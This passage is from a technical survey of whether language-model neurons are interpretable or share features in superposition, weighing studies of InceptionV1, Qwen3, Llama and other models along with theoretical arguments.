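The best-known example of such packing came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2020, Olah and colleagues showed that a neuron that detects cars in one layer connected to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons. Because dogs and cars rarely appear together, later layers could still tell them apart.

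Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it. If the network had stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons for later use, some later neurons should take that combination as input, but none do. Cammarata explains the connections as ordinary generalization and composition. Cammarata also never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

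Without a later neuron that reads the combination, the circuit is no longer evidence that the network used superposition. Superposition could still be present, because the definition requires only that some decoder can recover the feature. A probe might still detect cars from the dog neurons, but the signal could be a by-product that the network never uses.

#### The retrained network

The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural techniques that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If neurons had mixed features because there were too few of them, the mixing should have persisted in a network of the same size.

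The last layer may not need more features than neurons, though, because it has 1,024 neurons and the network only has to distinguish about 1,000 classes. Cammarata partly answers this objection by training versions of the network that cover a 300-fold range in size. Neurons in the small versions are also interpretable, but they represent coarser concepts. For example, a small network may have one neuron for cars where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

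Coarser neurons are an alternative to superposition only if the finer information is absent from the layer. If a decoder could recover details such as the kind of car from the activity of the whole layer, and could recover more of these details than the layer has neurons, the layer would be using superposition even though each neuron seemed to represent a single coarse feature. If no decoder could recover the details, the small network would have dropped them, as the toy networks drop their least important features.

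### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends what it responds to during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings, although each step was small.

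The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons* (2021), by Goh, Cammarata and colleagues. Cammarata has since watched neurons develop over training and reports the same pattern throughout, including in the original InceptionV1 architecture. When Cammarata retrained it, its least interpretable neurons extended into neighbouring concepts.

Recursive generalization and random packing both produce neurons with several meanings. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning should be close to one the neuron already had, whereas under random packing, the meanings should be no more closely related than any two features that rarely occur together.

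A researcher who looks for a chain of associations between two concepts can often find one, even between a cat and a car. Watching a neuron during training therefore gives better evidence than explaining it afterwards. In a stricter test, raters would judge both real chains and chains invented to link randomly chosen concepts, without knowing which were real.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't rule out superposition. It addresses which features share a neuron, but superposition also depends on whether a decoder can tell those features apart. If a decoder can use other neurons to determine whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself", it can recover both features even though they share a neuron.

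### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of the MLP neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audits count "poles" instead of neurons because a neuron in many recent models can have large positive or large negative values. Its activation is a product of two readings of the residual stream h:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (v · h)

Here g and v are the neuron's input weights. The function SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as v · h. A neuron can therefore respond to one thing with positive activations and to another with negative ones, and each sign counts as a pole.

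Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies found neurons much harder to interpret. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and GPT-4's explanations worked well for only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2. But these studies used different models, tools and standards, so the comparison doesn't show that modern neurons are that much cleaner.

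Cammarata stresses that the figures depend on the chosen thresholds. The most important choice is how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Including such cases mainly increases the number of related things a neuron responds to. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

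The tool can also cause errors. It made the *Titanic* neuron appear to have unrelated functions because it used only the text before each activation, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

*NeuronScope* (2026) used a different standard and emphasised the opposite result. It described many neurons in three open language models as polysemantic, sorted the texts that activate each neuron into distinct patterns, and explained each pattern separately. These explanations matched the neurons' activity better than those from existing single-pass methods. Both results could be right, because Cammarata would count several related patterns as one function with offshoots.

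### Finding a neuron's role from its connections

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata coauthored, followed up the essay with a technical study of another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Unlike Qwen3-32B, this model is a mixture of experts.

#### Removing weak activations

In one test, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

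This is good evidence that few neurons matter on any one token, but a layer that computes entirely in superposition could produce the same result. In the earlier universal-AND example, each neuron is connected to a random 5% of 1,000 inputs and outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are active. If ten inputs are active, only about 8.6% of the neurons have a nonzero output. Removing the rest would not change the layer's output, even though each neuron is connected to about 50 unrelated inputs.

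Removing many rare features can also raise the average loss only slightly. If the original loss were 2 nats, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058 nats. In the earlier invented example, each feature was active on one token in 100,000 and saved 0.1 nats when active, so removing 58,000 such features would cause the same rise. Rare features should be the most likely to share neurons, so a test based on average loss is least sensitive where superposition is most likely.

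#### From circuits to modes

The study's evidence about what neurons do is more relevant to the dispute. Tigges and colleagues classify a neuron's activations by the role they play in the computation, instead of asking only whether the activating texts have something in common:

1. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used its output. This gives a small circuit around the neuron.
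2. They group similar circuits. Each group is a "mode" of the neuron.
3. AI agents run experiments on the neuron and write a description of what it does.

Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode with a far greater causal effect than the others. One neuron mainly related to Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. They also note that the number of meanings can depend on what counts as a single concept, and grouping circuits by similarity requires a comparable choice.

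They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired at best.
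- **Writing new text.** The descriptions made it possible to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

A detection test is easier when the comparison passages are random text. To recognise a Colorado neuron's passages, the judge only has to separate texts about Colorado from texts about almost anything else, which is easier than separating them from texts about Utah. Korznikov and colleagues had also found that descriptions can partly predict activity along arbitrary directions, so it matters that Tigges and colleagues included random directions among their baselines. The text-writing test is less open to this objection, because text written from a description that merely fitted the sample would be unlikely to produce stronger activations than any in the sample.

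Other studies also support using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do. Their neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement were about as small and faithful as circuits made from latents, as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) notes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder latents as "neurons in disguise". If a trained dictionary often recovers the original neurons, researchers gain less from training one.

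### How one neuron can serve unrelated inputs

An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so the activation can only lengthen, shorten or reverse that vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

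One of their examples is a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that raises the score of "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has the same meaning in both prompts.

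A neuron can work this way because its gate responds to a weighted sum, and properties of either the password prompt or the Gospel prompt can make that sum large enough to activate the neuron. The neuron doesn't need to respond differently to the two prompts if "John" is useful in both, and other neurons can supply whatever differs. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a steering vector that the context switches on.

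Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read the output vectors. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which turns a vector into a list of related tokens. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

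This counts against the kind of sharing that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in their small network, where every active neuron contributed to several unrelated outputs and other neurons had to correct the errors. If language models worked the same way, unrelated concepts should often appear together.

But the lens might miss some of them. A vector that points weakly towards many features may not give a clear reading for any, and some features may not correspond to tokens. Anthropic's October 2026 update reports that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and a version of the lens designed to exclude them gives more reliable readings. The result is therefore better evidence about a neuron's strong, nameable effects than about its whole output.

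Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model recall a fact incorrectly, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This looks more like the compositional code for coloured shapes than random packing. A model may combine neurons for "disciple", "Gospel" and "John" instead of having one neuron for the whole fact.

### Larger models need more neurons

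In November 2026, a group writing as inneratom-ai published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tested whether the sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues holds for other models. The group fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons, counted across all layers, each model had to keep per token. The 23 open models they tested had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were ordinary (dense) models, and six were mixtures of experts.

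In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
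| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether larger models are "cleaner" therefore depends on whether one means the share or the number of active neurons. An explanation of a single prediction that included all 286,000 neurons would be very long, even if each neuron had a clear meaning. The result is weak evidence about superposition, since a larger model may need more active neurons simply because it computes more features, each with its own neuron.

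The group also corrected the figure from Tigges and colleagues. Those researchers had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but had left another expert whole because it is active on every token. Counting that shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit.

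#### How much comes from the router

Expert neurons looked unusually selective, activating most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but only when inneratom-ai measured them on the tokens the router had sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group then sorted the tokens with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors, instead of with the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. The comparison by Herbst and colleagues had the same problem.

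The group has not yet run this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a wider dispute over whether experts specialise in subject areas or mainly respond to token identity. In any case, routing can't explain the results of the audit of Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate in a separate study.

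### Why compression might occur only in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that a typical transformer stores extra features in nearly orthogonal directions in its residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere.

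Linsefors gives four reasons to doubt that MLP neurons are in superposition, one of which is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. A neuron that reads features from a residual stream in superposition already receives some interference. If the neurons were also in superposition, reading their combined outputs would add more, and the next layer would receive both errors.

Another reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. Consider a model with 50 layers, a stream of width 4,096 and 16,384 neurons in each layer. The model has 819,200 neurons in total, and they all write to the same 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the stream would receive 200 times as many output vectors as it has dimensions.

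A network could remove the noise by correcting errors, but Linsefors thinks the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. The neurons that corrected errors would not be available to compute new features. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, correction also doubles the number of layers.

The experiments on error correction and shared neurons only partly address these arguments. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found signs of error correction in six language models, but the correction could be removing interference that arises in the residual stream. Their small network learned to share neurons, but it had only one layer, so errors could not build up across layers.

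#### The count from parameter decomposition

The remaining reason is empirical. Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into simple parts, called subcomponents, instead of dividing its activations into features. Researchers train the subcomponents so that they add up to the original weights and the network needs only a few of them on any given input. A subcomponent is "alive" if the network needs it on some inputs. Linsefors notes that Goodfire, using a parameter decomposition method called VPD, found fewer live MLP subcomponents than MLP neurons.

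If an MLP layer computed more separate functions than it had neurons, a successful decomposition should find more live subcomponents than neurons. The lower count is therefore evidence against computation in superposition. It usefully complements the latent counts of sparse autoencoders, which depend on the chosen dictionary size.

But counting subcomponents has similar weaknesses to counting latents. The method could merge several rare functions, or miss functions that the data barely exercised. Both errors would make the count too low, and rare functions are the most likely to share neurons. Researchers could test for these errors by applying the method to a network known to compute in superposition, such as the one with 50 neurons and 100 functions, and checking whether it finds all 100.

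### Evidence that neurons still share features

Turner and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe neurons as polysemantic and say that each activation contributes to several features, depending on the context. They also say that weights are generally easier to interpret in terms of learned features than in terms of neurons. In their one-layer model, they found more helpful virtual weights than the model has parameters. This suggests that the model packs many useful connections into fewer parameters, but they demonstrated this packing in the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects it.

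Evidence from InceptionV1 also complicates Cammarata's account. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to split some polysemantic neurons in the early layers into cleaner features. Problems in the late layers can't explain why these neurons are polysemantic. But the split doesn't prove superposition, because dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without it, as Barez and colleagues point out.

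*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a more controlled test in a language model. Its MLP layers allow only a few neurons to be active at once, which made the neurons highly interpretable, with an automated score of 0.866. Because the researchers knew what these neurons meant, they could use them to trace how compression produces polysemantic neurons. The result supports a shortage of neurons as one possible cause of polysemanticity in networks trained on text, but it does not show that a shortage is the cause in models that have not been compressed this way.

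Features in ordinary language models can also involve several neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) broke the MLP activations of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 into groups of neurons that are active together. These groups were better than sparse autoencoders at steering the models. Related features often reused the same combinations of neurons, which is evidence against both a strict rule of one feature per neuron and random packing.

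### What interpretable neurons can refute

The recent findings count most against the idea that neurons are arbitrary mixtures of features. If each neuron served a dozen unrelated features, researchers should rarely find one main role for it, and its output should often contain several unrelated concepts. But superposition doesn't require arbitrary sharing. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained on word statistics, related words shared dimensions, and many of the words could still be recovered.

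Interpretable neurons would refute superposition among neurons only if each neuron represented a single feature. The layer then couldn't have more features than neurons, provided every feature activates at least one neuron. An estimate that 90% of poles have one main job is much weaker evidence against superposition. If 2% of the neurons in a layer of 16,384 remained unexplained, those 328 neurons would have enough dimensions, by Vompa's formula, to store a million features with two active at a time. A layer could therefore have far more features than neurons even if 98% of its neurons were interpretable, though this calculation doesn't show that any model uses its neurons this way.

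*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron corresponding to a simple concept is useful whatever happens elsewhere in the model, because researchers can read part of the model's algorithm from it. But such neurons don't rule out superposition in the residual stream. Many neurons with distinct meanings would increase the pressure for superposition there if later layers need to distinguish their outputs. Many of those outputs may be redundant or irrelevant to later layers, though, so the number of neurons isn't a count of features.

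Most of the observations fit more than one account:

| Observation | If neurons mostly have their own features | If neurons share features in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Most neurons have one main role | Expected | Possible if the shared features are related, weak or rare |
| Few neurons matter on each token | Expected | Also expected, because features are sparse |
| One neuron adds "John" in unrelated contexts | The feature is the output, "John" | The contexts share a neuron, and other neurons distinguish them |
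| Several neurons together identify "social security" | The neurons represent simpler properties that combine | Expected |
| Retraining InceptionV1 at the same size makes its last layer interpretable | Expected | Possible if the task needs no more features than neurons |
| Parameter decomposition finds fewer parts than neurons | Expected | Possible if the method merges or misses rare functions |
| Unrelated tokens interfere in the residual stream | Compatible, because the stream is narrower | Compatible, but not evidence about neurons |

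Testing neurons on rare inputs could help decide between the accounts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the two Goodfire publications, argues that their conclusions depend on which texts the researchers used. It suggests testing neurons on nonsense, malicious prompts, tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A different set of texts can change a neuron's apparent meaning, as with the neuron that appeared to be about "Schönhe" in a larger sample.

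Besides finding unusual texts that activate a neuron, researchers would need to show that the model uses these rare responses, because a neuron might respond to nonsense by accident. For example, they could remove only those responses and check whether specific predictions get worse. If they found more such features in one MLP layer than it has neurons, and could recover each of them, the layer would be in superposition even if most of its neurons had one obvious main role.
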